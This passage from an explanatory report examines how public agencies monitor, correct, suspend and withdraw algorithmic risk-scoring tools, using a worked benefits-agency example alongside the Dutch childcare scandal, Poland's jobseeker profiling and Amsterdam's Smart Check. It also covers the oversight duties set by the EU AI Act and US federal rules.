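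Green also argues that an agency should repair or stop using a tool that needs constant overriding, although regulators often treat frequent overrides as a sign of healthy review. The benefits agency's tool is an example, because even officers who clear 420 wrong flags a month leave 280 people with a wrong decision. He also argues that review requirements shift the blame for a bad system from senior managers to frontline staff.

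In Allegheny County, staff made up for many of the tool's errors. Green mentions this evidence but gives more weight to contrary studies. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, consider the research mixed and cite other cases in which operators caught a machine's mistakes. They also describe a design in which the machine produces a set of possible answers that very probably includes the right one. If the set contains only one answer, that answer becomes the decision. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. This made decisions more accurate for some tasks, but when the machine's only answer is wrong, nobody reviews it.

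One could also reply that the alternatives to review may be worse. If the agency dismissed its officers and kept the tool, all 700 wrong flags would stand. If it dropped the tool and had the officers check 1,000 claims at random, about 50 would be faulty, compared with 300 of the 1,000 flagged claims, but no flag would prejudice the officers against the other 950. Whether the tool is worth keeping therefore depends on how many wrong flags the officers clear, and on how the agency weighs a wrongly refused claim against a wrongly paid one.

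Green would also keep the reviewers. He proposes that an agency should have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, and show evidence that the planned human review works. The public would then have to review and approve this justification before the agency could use the tool. An agency can test its reviewers before they use the system by giving them old claims whose correct outcome it already knows, with the tool's flags attached, and counting how many wrong flags they clear. If they clear only 10%, the agency should not tell the public that its officers are a safeguard.

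Green's strongest point therefore holds despite the better results from Allegheny. One county's success with one tool does not show that another agency's reviewers will catch errors, so each agency needs evidence about its own reviewers.

### Four conditions for effective review

Sterz and colleagues argue that a person's oversight is effective at reducing risk if and only if that person meets all four of the conditions they name.

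| Condition | What it means | How an officer could fail to meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The person can change the system or its effects enough to prevent the harm | The officer clears a flag, but the payment software still blocks the claim |
| Epistemic access | The person knows enough about the situation, the risks and the possible actions | The screen shows a risk level but none of the evidence |
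| Self-control | The person can choose a course of action and carry it out, which includes staying attentive | The officer is too tired to concentrate on the last claims of the day |
| Fitting intentions | The person wants to reduce the risk | The officer cares only about closing claims quickly |

These conditions resemble the legal tests of meaningful involvement, but courts ask whether the decision was really the officer's, while Sterz and colleagues ask whether the officer can prevent harm. Attention and motivation therefore matter more here. An officer who reads every file but privately thinks most claimants are cheats might satisfy a court and still uphold hundreds of wrong flags.

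The conditions help explain the experiments' results. The recruiters and bankers could choose whomever they liked and knew that the generic AI took account of gender, so they had causal power and at least some of the relevant knowledge. The interviews suggest that they fell short on the fourth condition, because participants put the company's interests before fairness. In Allegheny, staff could read the original records, so they had a way to tell when a score was wrong.

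The conditions can also affect one another. In an experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), people oversaw a drone that crashed. Those given no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker link between their actions and the crash, than those who had one. Officers whose managers discourage overrides may similarly stop trying to understand the claims. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that managers can influence overseers' motivation by making the job varied and giving them some autonomy. This is plausible, but the paper draws on design workshops and theory, and does not show that more satisfied reviewers catch more errors.

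Sterz and colleagues derived the four conditions by argument, not by measuring reviewers. The second condition is also slightly circular, because they count a person's knowledge as sufficient when it is enough to achieve the goal. The list is therefore more useful for explaining why a review will fail than for predicting how well it will work.

### Training, explanations, time and deciding first

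General training has a poor record. Green cites research in which automation bias persisted even after people had been trained and explicitly told to check the system. More specific training may do better. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* recommends giving users accurate expectations of how a system performs, and notes that their first experiences with it strongly shape how they use it later. The benefits agency could start new officers on a set of old claims in which seven out of ten flags are wrong, and show them the correct result after each claim. Officers would also need to practise on claims without flags to build the experience that De-Arteaga and colleagues thought so useful in Allegheny.

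Explanations help reviewers less than most policies assume. In studies that Green reviews, they didn't help people use predictions better and sometimes made people trust wrong ones more. In Gaudeul and colleagues' study, participants could see on screen that the generic AI had marked an applicant down for being a woman, but they followed it as often as the fair one. The Allegheny tool gave no explanation. De-Arteaga and colleagues think an explanation might have exposed the fault, but might also have discouraged staff from opening the original records.

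This seems to conflict with Galetta and Hofmann's view that detailed reasons are a precondition for review. Both can be true if reasons help only when they point to something the officer can verify, such as a payslip that doesn't match the declared income. The studies do not test this directly, so the agency should try any explanations on its own staff before paying for them.

Evidence on review time is mostly indirect. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research that time pressure and complex tasks can make people rely more on a system, and they believe that having time to read the records helped the Allegheny staff. None of this shows how many minutes are enough. An officer can hardly compare a year of payslips with a claim in four minutes, so cutting the time that far would probably ruin the review. But 42 minutes will not help much if the officer spends them on generic checks, as many of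 the programmers did.

Reviewers could also record their own judgment before they see the system's. This should make it harder for them to adopt the system's answer without thinking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists slow, deliberate thinking among the possible remedies for automation bias. Recording judgments first would also show the agency how often the system changes a reviewer's mind, and in which direction.

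At the benefits agency, however, hiding the flag would achieve nothing by itself. The officers review only flagged claims, so they know the tool has flagged every claim they see. The agency would have to mix in unflagged claims without telling officers which were which. Adding 100 unflagged claims a month would cut the average time per claim from 42 minutes to 38.

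## Monitoring a system in use

An officer who judged every claim correctly could still miss a serious fault in the benefits tool, because some faults appear only across many claims. Suppose the share of wrong flags rises from 70% to 75%. An officer who reviews 200 flags a month would see about 150 wrong ones instead of 140, which could easily be chance. Across all 1,000 flags, the number rises from 700 to 750. The increase of 50 is more than three times the usual random variation, so an analyst who counts all the flags has good reason to look for a cause.

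This is an example of drift. The cause might be a new benefit rule that allows a type of income the tool still flags as suspicious. TIGTA's *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025), an audit by the inspector general for the US tax agency (IRS), gives major changes in tax law as a reason to re-evaluate a model. It also repeats advice from Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), that agencies should decide and document in advance how much drift they will accept.

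### Measures, benchmarks and logs

The benefits agency should choose its benchmarks before it sees any results, since almost any figure can be made to look acceptable afterwards. It might use these benchmarks:

| Measure | Expected value | Report it if |
|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged each month | 1,000 | Below 900 or above 1,100 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 70% | Above 75% |
| Share of flags that officers override | 42%, if they clear 60% of wrong flags and no right ones | It changes by more than 5 points |
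| Faulty claims among unflagged ones | 2.2% | Above 3% over a year |
| Wrong flags among correct claims, by group | Similar in every group | One group's rate is over 1.5 times another's |

These limits allow for chance variation. With 10,000 claims a month, for example, the number of flags will usually stay within about 60 of its average if nothing has changed.

The measures are also easier to interpret together. If officers start to override more flags, the tool may have become worse, the officers may have become more careful, or a manager may have given them new instructions. If a separate check shows that 70% of flags are wrong, the same as before, the tool is probably not the cause.

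To calculate these figures, the agency needs a log entry for every claim, including unflagged ones. Each entry should record the tool's version and score, any decision an officer made and the reason for it, and any later correction.

### Finding out the right answer

The right answer is harder to establish. The officer's decision is weak evidence of it, because the officer may have followed the tool. Suppose 700 of 1,000 flags were wrong and officers cleared only 10% of those. The agency would record only 70 wrong flags, and the tool would seem to be right 93% of the time. A second officer should therefore re-check a sample of claims from scratch, without seeing the flag or the first decision. Successful appeals are also useful evidence, but many people who receive a wrong decision never appeal.

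Evidence of whether a system's outputs were right may also come late. One IRS model suggests which issues to examine on individual tax returns. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration found that examinations of returns for 2021 began in October 2022 at the earliest, and the model last ran on those returns in February 2023. Most examination results therefore came too late to improve the model for that year. Until results arrive, an agency has to rely on earlier signs, such as the number of flags and overrides.

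A more serious difficulty is that an agency learns the truth only about the cases it investigates. This is the selective-outcome problem, which researchers also call the "selective labels" problem. The benefits agency's officers can find at most the 300 faulty claims that the tool flagged. The agency's files contain no evidence of the other 200, so the tool appears to have caught every faulty claim when it caught only 60% of them. Retraining the tool on the officers' findings could make this worse, because those findings would add data about the kinds of claim the old version flagged and none about the rest.

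TIGTA recommended that the IRS use examination results to refine its models, for example by looking at issues that examiners had added themselves and that led to a tax adjustment. This would show what the models miss on the returns people examine, but not which other returns they should have examined. To learn that, an agency has to investigate some cases at random.

### A random check of unflagged claims

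If the benefits agency checks 300 of its 9,000 unflagged claims at random, it should find about 7 faulty ones. The expected estimate is 2.2%, with a margin of about 1.7 percentage points at the usual 95% confidence level:

1.96 × √(0.022 × 0.978 ÷ 300) ≈ 0.017

The tool could therefore be missing about 50 to 350 faulty claims a month, which means it catches between 46% and 86% of all faulty claims. This estimate is imprecise, but it is enough to conclude that the tool misses some. A smaller check could mislead the agency, because a random sample of 90 claims would contain no faulty ones about one time in eight, and a manager might take that as a sign that the tool is working well.

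At 42 minutes each, 300 checks would take 210 hours, or 30% of the officers' time. The agency could instead check 100 claims a month. That would take 70 hours a month and produce 1,200 checks in a year, which would reduce the margin to about 0.8 points. However, a sudden change would take longer to show up.

Random checks can trouble people who have given no cause for suspicion, since about 293 of the 300 claims would be correct. The harm is greatest where a check is intrusive or delays a payment. The agency can avoid most of this harm by paying the claims as normal and checking them against documents it already holds. If it instead kept investigating only the people the tool selects, it would not know whether they were the right ones.

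### Comparing groups

The agency's claimants belong to two groups, A and B. The table covers only correct claims, so every flag in it is wrong.

| Group | Correct claims | Wrongly flagged | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7,600 | 418 | 5.5% |
| B | 1,900 | 282 | 14.8% |
| Total | 9,500 | 700 | 7.4% |

A correct claim from group B is 2.7 times as likely to be reviewed as one from group A. The gap is 9.3 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 1.7, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

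Officers can't see this in any single file. Each officer sees an average of 84 wrong flags a month on group A and 56 on group B, so an officer might well conclude that the tool is harder on group A. The share of flags that are wrong could also be the same for both groups, at seven in ten. To find the gap, someone has to divide each group's wrong flags by all its correct claims, most of which no officer ever opens. The agency doesn't know exactly how many unflagged claims are correct, but it can estimate the number from the random check.

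The comparison doesn't explain the gap, and removing group membership from the tool's data may not close it. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, studied about 148 million American tax returns and 780,000 audits. The IRS does not record race, so the researchers estimated it from names and neighbourhoods, and compared some estimates with the race people reported themselves. Although the IRS selected audits without knowing anyone's race, it audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of non-Black taxpayers.

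Much of the gap arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers. To find out why, the researchers needed to know what audits of other people would have found, so they used nearly 72,000 audits of randomly selected taxpayers to simulate different selection rules. The main cause was the IRS's policy of looking for people who overclaimed credits rather than for the largest amounts of unpaid tax. If it had pursued unpaid tax of every kind, it would have audited Black claimants of the credit less often than other claimants and found more money, though each audit would have cost more. An examiner could correctly find an overclaimed credit in every file without noticing the gap or its cause.

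Comparing only broad groups can also hide large differences within them. According to SIEPR, an economic research institute at Stanford, single Black men with dependents who claimed the credit were nearly 20 times as likely to be audited as non-Black claimants who filed jointly. An agency should therefore compare combinations of characteristics where it has enough cases.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

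In the Netherlands, people outside the government helped expose a discriminatory pattern in childcare benefits. The tax authority, which paid the benefits, used a model that scored applications by risk of inaccuracy. A daycare centre in Almere realised that half its parents had lost the benefit and that almost all of them had foreign backgrounds. A childminding agency in Eindhoven noticed that a tax official was keeping records on parents with dual nationality. Their reports led the data protection authority to investigate, according to Dutch News (2019). The daycare centre knew many of the families, so it could see a pattern that an official handling one file at a time could not.

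The data protection authority published its findings in July 2020 and called the use of a second nationality "unlawful, discriminatory, and therefore improper", according to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020). The tax authority should have deleted its records of dual nationality in 2014, but still held them on more than 1.4 million people in May 2018. The regulator later fined the tax authority €2.75 million, according to IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*.

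Human review did not stop the discrimination. Officials examined high-risk applications by hand, but Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that they received no information about why the model had given a high score. They therefore could not tell when nationality had raised the score. An explanation might have helped, but they would still have needed to compare many families to see how much nationality mattered.

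Tens of thousands of parents were falsely accused of fraud and told to repay thousands of euros, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). That year, a parliamentary commission described those in power as "blind to people, blind to justice and blind to people's rights". Monitoring might have exposed the pattern years earlier, but it could not have fixed every problem. In its summary of the inquiry, BTW Media warns against blaming the model alone. Politicians had pressed for tougher enforcement, the law left officials little discretion, and courts upheld harsh results.

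The data protection authority warned in its annual report for 2023 that other government agencies still widely used "ill-considered" algorithms that discriminate, and that "very little has changed", as Dutch News' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024) reports.

Agencies cannot compare groups without information about who belongs to which, but the Dutch tax authority broke the law partly by keeping such information. The benefits agency should establish a legal basis for collecting group data and give access only to the people who monitor the tool, so that neither the tool nor the officers can use the data to decide claims. If the agency is not allowed to collect the data, it could consider estimates like those of Elzayn and colleagues, though these also raise privacy questions.

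### Monitoring the reviewers

The agency also has to monitor its officers, since reviewers' ability to catch errors varies widely. The easiest measure is the override rate, the share of flags that officers reject. The agency can't judge from a low override rate whether officers are catching errors unless it also knows how often the tool is wrong.

An override rate of 70% wouldn't prove that the officers judge flags well either. Suppose they cleared 700 of the 1,000 flags at random. On average they would clear 490 wrong flags and 210 right ones, leaving 210 wrong flags in place. Officers who made no mistakes would have the same override rate.

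Comparing officers is more informative, provided the agency assigns claims at random. If one officer overrides 10% of flags and the others override about 45%, the agency should find out why, although the unusual officer may be right. The agency could also give the same claims to two officers and see how often they agree. IRS managers told TIGTA that different employees reached different results when they screened the same pool of tax returns by hand.

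The agency can measure accuracy directly by continuing to test its officers after launch, mixing claims with known answers, called seeded test cases, into their normal work. Each officer might receive twelve a month, ten with wrong flags and two with right ones. If all the flags were wrong, an officer who cleared every claim would get a perfect score. The 60 test claims would take 42 hours, or 6% of the officers' time.

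One month of test claims is too few to judge an individual officer. An officer who clears six of the ten wrong flags could have a long-run success rate from about 30% to over 80%. After a year and 120 wrongly flagged test claims, the margin of error would be about 9 percentage points. The agency could also create two versions of a test claim that differ only in the claimant's group and give them to different officers. Over many claims, this would show whether officers accept wrong flags more often for group B.

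Managers should tell officers that test claims exist and make sure the results never affect a real claimant. They should also be careful about punishing low scores, because worried officers might spend their time trying to spot the tests. A low score may also result from a confusing screen or too many claims.

### Legal duties to monitor

The EU's AI Act divides the work between provider and deployer. For a new type of benefits tool, these duties begin in December 2027.

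| Article | Who | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 26(5) | Deployer | Monitor the system according to its instructions, and report risks and serious incidents |
| 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on how the system performs in use |
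| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents to the national regulator, normally within 15 days |

Article 26 does not require public authorities to keep logs for at least a year, although the website Agent Liability EU says they must. The deployer must report a serious incident immediately, first to the provider and then to the importer or distributor and the regulator. If it cannot reach the provider, the reporting rules in Article 73 apply to the deployer instead, according to the European Commission's text of Article 26.

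The weakest point is that deployers must monitor "on the basis of the instructions for use". If the instructions cover only overall accuracy, the benefits agency could arguably comply without comparing groups or checking unflagged claims. Serious incidents include breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, so the gap between groups A and B might count as one if it amounts to unlawful discrimination. But deployers must report an incident only once they have "identified" it, and an agency that never compares groups is unlikely to identify this one.

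The April 2023 version of Canada's directive on automated decisions required departments to monitor outcomes on a schedule, whatever the system's impact level. They had to look for unintended results and check that the system still complied with the law. The directive left them to choose the measures.

Memorandum M-25-21, from the White House budget office (OMB), requires ongoing monitoring only for high-impact AI. Agencies must test and periodically review these systems "where feasible". They must design their monitoring to detect unforeseen circumstances and changes in the system, its data or the way people use it, which would include most causes of drift. Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document the monitoring and other required safeguards or safely stop using the AI.

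### How far agencies monitor in practice

Compliance with the American deadline was patchy. The news site FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done and reported the results in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance fields for all 90 of its deployed high-impact uses. NASA said its only high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory listed the monitoring protocols as still in progress. The Department of Energy reclassified two uses as not high-impact, which exempted them. The departments of Justice and Homeland Security were among those that had published no update.

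AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* counts what agencies reported in the government's 2025 inventory.

| Ongoing monitoring of high-impact uses | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Established | 40 | 9% |
| In progress | 87 | 20% |
| Not stated | 318 | 71% |
| Total | 445 | 100% |

An agency may monitor a system even if its entry is blank, and the count may not include the April 2026 updates. But the entries are the agencies' own claims, so some of the 40 may have weaker monitoring than the entries suggest. Information about Homeland Security remained scarce in October, when *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) argued that the department had not met even the administration's minimal transparency standards.

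An agency can also avoid the duty by classifying nothing as high-impact. The Small Business Administration had identified no high-impact uses by April. In September its inspector general told it to classify such uses better, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026).

Auditors have looked most closely at the IRS. In its 2025 audit, TIGTA found that the agency had tested its models carefully before launch, using randomised pilots and past audit results, but had no adequate process for checking afterwards whether they worked better than the old methods. The federal inspectors' website lists all three of TIGTA's recommendations as open, including one for a plan to measure performance and correct drift.

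Later audits found similar gaps. In June 2026, TIGTA said the IRS should develop a way to measure the accuracy of its debt-collection chatbots (Glover, 2026, *IRS Should Analyze Chatbot Applications, TIGTA Says*). In September, it found that four of the five AI uses it examined had no testing documents, although staff said they had checked the data. The IRS promised to complete impact assessments for its deployed high-impact uses by November 2026, seven months after the deadline (FedScoop, 2026, *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*).

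GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests two reasons why the IRS may be slow to improve its monitoring. More than a quarter of the 126 AI uses in the agency's internal inventory had no stated benefit, which leaves little to measure their performance against. The IRS also has fewer people to do the work. It had agreed, "subject to staffing constraints", to monitor its models as TIGTA recommended, and its research and analytics group has since told GAO that it lost 63 employees who worked on AI.

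## The authority to correct, suspend and withdraw

Suppose an analyst at the benefits agency discovers that the tool flags correct claims from group B at 2.7 times the rate for group A. Monitoring has revealed the problem, but nothing changes for those claimants until somebody with the authority to act decides what to do. That decision is the step from monitoring to supervision. The agency can override a single flag, reopen past decisions, suspend the tool or withdraw it permanently.

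No one person should hold all four powers. An officer reviewing a file can judge that claim but can't tell from it whether the whole tool should be stopped, and a senior official can't read 1,000 files a month. The table gives a suggested holder for each power at the agency and what they would need to use it.

| Power | Who can act without permission | Trigger fixed in advance | Manual fallback | Protection from penalty |
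|---|---|---|---|---|
| Override one flag | Case officer | Evidence in the file contradicts the flag | The officer decides from the documents | Managers set no limit on cleared flags |
| Reopen past decisions | Head of appeals | A confirmed fault that affected earlier claims | Different officers re-check the files | Old mistakes don't lower a team's performance rating |
| Suspend the tool | Accountable official, or the analyst on duty for up to two days | A measure passes its stop limit | The agency pays claims as normal and checks a random sample | Nobody faces discipline for a mistaken pause made in good faith |
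| Withdraw the tool | Accountable official | The tool still misses its targets after a repair | A permanent procedure with enough staff | Money already spent doesn't count against the official |

### Overriding one output

Article 14(4)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires that the overseer be able to override the system's output "in any particular situation". An overseer who can only request an override does not have this power, because the manager who must approve each request holds it.

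In Poland's jobseeker system, which ran from 2014 to 2019, advisers could override a jobseeker's classification but rarely did. Roughly a third of jobseekers were placed in the lowest of the three profiles, which excluded them from most support. Because they had no right of appeal, an adviser's override was their main protection against a wrong classification.

Advisers changed only 0.58% of profiles, according to ministry figures reported in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska). Yet 49.3% of advisers had changed at least one, so many knew how. In *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025) put the share of corrections below 4%. At a rate of 0.58%, officers at the benefits agency would clear about six flags a month, although 700 are wrong.

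There is little reason to think the classifications were right often enough to justify so few overrides. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur found that the ministry had tuned the formula to put 60% of jobseekers in the middle profile and 20% in each of the others. It later changed the targets to 70% and 15% respectively, which it expected, according to its own documents, to affect hundreds of thousands of people. Nobody had analysed statistically whether the profiles matched what jobseekers needed.

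Workload explains part of the advisers' behaviour. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people per adviser. The average profiling interview took 5.2 minutes that December, and in 2015, 69% of interviews took four minutes at most. The questionnaire had 24 questions, and the software could fill in only eight from existing records.

The software also made it harder for advisers to disagree with a profile than to accept it. They had to type a justification only if they changed the profile. An on-screen warning reminded them that the system recorded every change, and the ministry could inspect these records. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that staff feared repercussions from supervisors if somebody later questioned a decision, and the local managers who discouraged changes gave them good reason to.

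Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, found that advisers were reluctant to override the algorithm although they were critical of it, and attributed this partly to policy and to the way offices worked. Training advisers to recognise automation bias would probably have achieved little, because they already had doubts and lacked a safe way to act on them.

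The ministry also gave advisers poor guidance on when to override a profile. Its handbook allowed them to change one if they sensed a discrepancy between a jobseeker's attitude and answers. This made the override a way to catch suspected cheats, when it should have been at least as useful to jobseekers the questionnaire had misjudged. The benefits agency could give its officers clearer grounds for an override, such as a payslip that confirms the declared income, and make clearing a flag take no more effort than upholding it.

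### Reopening past decisions

An override helps only the claimant whose file is open. Suppose the drift described earlier, in which a new income rule raises the share of wrong flags from 70% to 75%, lasts three months before the agency finds the cause. The drift would add 150 wrong flags, and if officers cleared 60% of them, 60 people would still have lost money. Many of them would never appeal, so the head of appeals should be able to order a re-check without waiting for complaints.

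The time this takes depends on the agency's records. In those three months, officers would have upheld 1,650 flags. Rereading all these files at 42 minutes each would take 1,155 hours, more than a month and a half of the five officers' time. If the log shows which item of income led to each flag, the agency can limit the search to the claims that the fault affected. But officers also upheld 840 flags that were wrong for other reasons, and the narrower search would miss most of those.

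Neither Article 14 nor the duty to monitor in Article 26(5) requires an agency to review decisions it made before it noticed a fault. The power to reopen those decisions has to come from national administrative law, which may set time limits. Agencies should also decide beforehand whether they will correct overpayments as well as underpayments. Paying people what they are owed is fairly simple, but recovering money from claims the tool wrongly approved may mean demanding it from people who spent it in good faith.

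### Suspending the system

The safe stop that Article 14(4)(e) requires can be "a stop button or a similar procedure". What counts as safe depends on the service. If the benefits agency's payment software holds back every claim that has no score, switching off the tool would leave 10,000 people without money. This tool stops safely only if claims continue to payment, and the agency should test that they do before launch.

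Article 26(5) requires a deployer to suspend use of a high-risk system if it has reason to consider that the system may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions. It must also tell the provider or distributor and the national regulator without undue delay. "Risk" here includes a risk to fundamental rights that goes beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the system's purpose. The deployer doesn't need proof of the risk. On a fair reading, the gap between groups A and B would meet this test once the duty applies, unless the agency had a good explanation for it.

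The Act doesn't say who inside the agency makes this judgment or how large a gap has to be to require suspension. The agency might therefore set a stop limit above its reporting limit. It already asks for a report if one group's rate of wrong flags is over 1.5 times another's, and it could require suspension at twice the rate. At 2.7 times, the accountable official would then have to stop the tool instead of spending the next three months asking for further analysis.

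Suspension has a price, which the agency should work out in advance. With the tool off, the officers could check 1,000 claims at random.

| Per month | With the tool | Random checks |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty claims that reach an officer | 300 | 50 |
| Correct claims under review, group A | 5.5% | 10% |
| Correct claims under review, group B | 14.8% | 10% |

Group B would be better off and group A worse off, and 450 faulty claims instead of 200 would pass without review. An official who already knows these figures will find it easier to stop the tool.

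The accountable official may be on holiday when a fault appears, so the analyst on duty should be able to pause the tool for two days. A mistaken two-day pause would leave about 30 faulty claims unflagged, a small harm compared with letting a serious fault run until someone senior returns. Only the accountable official should decide when to restart the tool, after seeing test results that show the measure is back within its limit.

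### Withdrawing it

Withdrawal makes sense when a repair has failed or the tool turns out to be no better than what it replaced. The US government's memorandum M-25-21 instead requires federal agencies to safely discontinue a high-impact use that has neither the required safeguards nor a waiver. An inspector can easily check this by asking for the documents. However, missing paperwork is a poor measure of harm, because the rule could remove a harmless tool and leave a harmful one with a complete file in use.

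Poland's system also ended for a reason largely unrelated to its performance. The state audit office found it ineffective and potentially discriminatory, and in an official evaluation 44% of local job centres called it useless in their daily work, according to AlgorithmWatch. The local offices could not switch it off, and the ministry, which could, kept it running. In 2018 the Constitutional Tribunal ruled that parliament should have specified in a statute which personal data the system could use, instead of the government doing so by regulation. The government then scrapped profiling in 2019. If the ministry had set performance limits in 2014, it might have stopped much sooner.

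Amsterdam did stop its model, Smart Check, early. The model screened welfare applications to select which to investigate. Investigators can demand bank statements and make unannounced home visits, and more than half of their investigations of applications found no wrongdoing. The city wanted to carry out fewer investigations, uncover errors in a higher share of them, and avoid bias.

Amsterdam first ran the model on the previous year's applications and had experts re-investigate those it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the team knew that the city would cancel the project if they could not correct this. They changed the weight of different groups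 in the training data, and the gap by nationality almost disappeared in tests.

In summer 2023 Amsterdam tried the corrected model on real applicants. The results come from Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, except for the information about caseworkers and the figure for men, which come from Pulitzer Center.

| Who was more likely to get a wrong flag | Caseworkers | Model before correction | Corrected model in the pilot |
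|---|---|---|---|
| By sex | Women | Men, by 14% | Women, by 22% |
| By nationality | Dutch | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Dutch |

The pilot also led to more investigations, while the chance of finding an application that deserved one barely changed, so the model missed its main targets. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have reduced investigations by raising the score at which the model flagged someone. The bias was harder to explain, because it had reversed direction after the correction. A second correction might have looked just as good in tests and failed again on real applicants.

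Political pressure contributed to the decision, along with bias and poor results. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes this pressure mounting before officials ended the project. The reported end dates vary, probably because the city withdrew in steps. The *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register gives September 2023 as the end of use. The city announced in November 2023 that it would shelve the pilot, and abandoned the whole project in autumn 2024.

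Case-by-case review could not have replaced this decision. According to the Algorithm Register, one employee checked whether a flagged application warranted investigation, a second investigated it and a third decided on the benefit. They could correct mistakes in individual files, but could not tell from a single file that the model was biased against women.

In March 2022, more than a year before the pilot, a council of benefit recipients and advocates had asked the city to discontinue the experiment. The council persuaded the city to drop some variables, such as age, but had no power to stop the project. Giving an advisory body a veto might go too far, since elected officials answer for the welfare system. The city could still have agreed to respond publicly to the council's objections before testing the model on real people.

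Withdrawal was easier for Amsterdam than for Poland because the city was running a short pilot and its caseworkers could resume the screening. But Amsterdam made the avoidable mistake of letting the model replace the caseworkers' screening completely during the pilot, so it could no longer compare the two on the same applications. If caseworkers had continued to screen a random share, the city would have had a better basis for its decision and a fallback already in operation. The city also left its public record out of date, and in September 2025 the register entry still stated that the model could pick applications for investigation better than staff.

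### Do easy overrides bring back human bias?

When Amsterdam dropped its model, it went back to caseworkers who, in the city's own test, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Such bias is a serious concern when making overrides easy. Consistency is another, because a tool treats identical claims alike, while one officer may clear a flag that another upholds. The EDPS cites a warning that human bias can undermine an algorithm's consistency, and American judges have used their discretion over risk scores more harshly against Black defendants. Polish policymakers introduced profiling partly to replace advisers' "subjective" judgment with something uniform.

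Yet making overrides difficult did not make profiling in Poland consistent. Advisers still had to interpret what jobseekers told them and choose from fixed answers. The 22 possible obstacles to work did not include homelessness, so one adviser might record it as "too much competition" and another as a health problem. Some made sure a homeless person ended up in the lowest profile whatever the score. Advisers were still using their judgment, but they used it while entering data, where their choices were not recorded as overrides and nobody could review them.

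An agency can instead ask officers to record their reasons for overrides and have a colleague review a sample. This answers the objection well, but Poland also required recorded reasons, and the requirement discouraged advisers from overriding at all. Such a requirement is less likely to deter overrides if upholding a flag takes the same effort. If the benefits agency asked for a two-minute note on every flagged claim, whatever the officer decided, the notes would take 33 hours a month, about 5% of the officers' time. Reviewers should then check both upheld and cleared flags, and use what they find to improve the tool and the guidance before they consider blaming anyone.

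The objection has more force when an override hurts the person concerned. Clearing a wrong flag spares someone an unjustified refusal, but an officer who acts against a claimant the tool did not flag may be relying on prejudice. The agency could let officers clear flags alone but require a second officer's agreement before anyone refuses an unflagged claim. Some faulty claims would get through as a result, which is acceptable when seven in ten flags are wrong. The agency should reconsider this arrangement if it buys a tool that is right far more often than its officers.

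## What makes a person responsible for the decision

Once the benefits agency lets officers clear flags by themselves, managers may want to hold them responsible for every flag they get wrong. Whether that would be fair depends on what "responsible" means, and the word has at least four meanings.

| Meaning | The question | At the benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | Whose job is it? | An officer must check each flagged claim |
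| Accountability | Who has to explain what happened, and to whom? | The accountable official must tell parliament why group B gets more wrong flags |
| Blame | Who acted badly? | An officer refused a claim without opening the payslips |
| Liability | Who must pay or put things right under the law? | The agency must pay a claimant it wrongly refused |

Responsibility for paying what is owed and blame for how a decision was made can fall on different people. The agency owes a claimant her money even if every member of staff acted well. An officer who guessed without opening the file deserves some blame, including when he guessed correctly.

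Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, gave the standard definition of accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). It is a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, court or auditor. The actor has to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. An official named in a register is therefore not accountable unless somebody can question them and act on a bad answer.

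### Control and knowledge

Since Aristotle, philosophers have usually set two conditions for blame. The person must have had some control over what happened, and must have known what they were doing or been at fault for not knowing.

Monitoring mainly provides knowledge, and supervision adds control. The agency's analyst may know that the tool treats group B badly but can only report it. She would be to blame for keeping quiet, but not for what the accountable official does with her report. A case officer knows what is in the file in front of him and controls the outcome of that claim, but he does not know about the 200 faulty claims the tool misses each month and cannot control what happens to them.

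The accountable official has the most control but may know the least, because she never opens a file. Monitoring reports would inform her, but she could then no longer claim ignorance, so she might prefer not to commission any. Avoiding the reports shouldn't excuse her. If she decided against a monthly check of 100 unflagged claims that would have revealed a problem, she is at fault for not knowing about it.

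An officer can also have less control over a decision than his written authority implies. Poland's employment advisers, for example, were allowed to override the system but feared the consequences of doing so. An officer in that position deserves less blame.

### Does naming an overseer make someone responsible?

Institutions often reassure the public that a named person oversees the system, so a person is responsible for its decisions. Written out in full, the argument goes like this:

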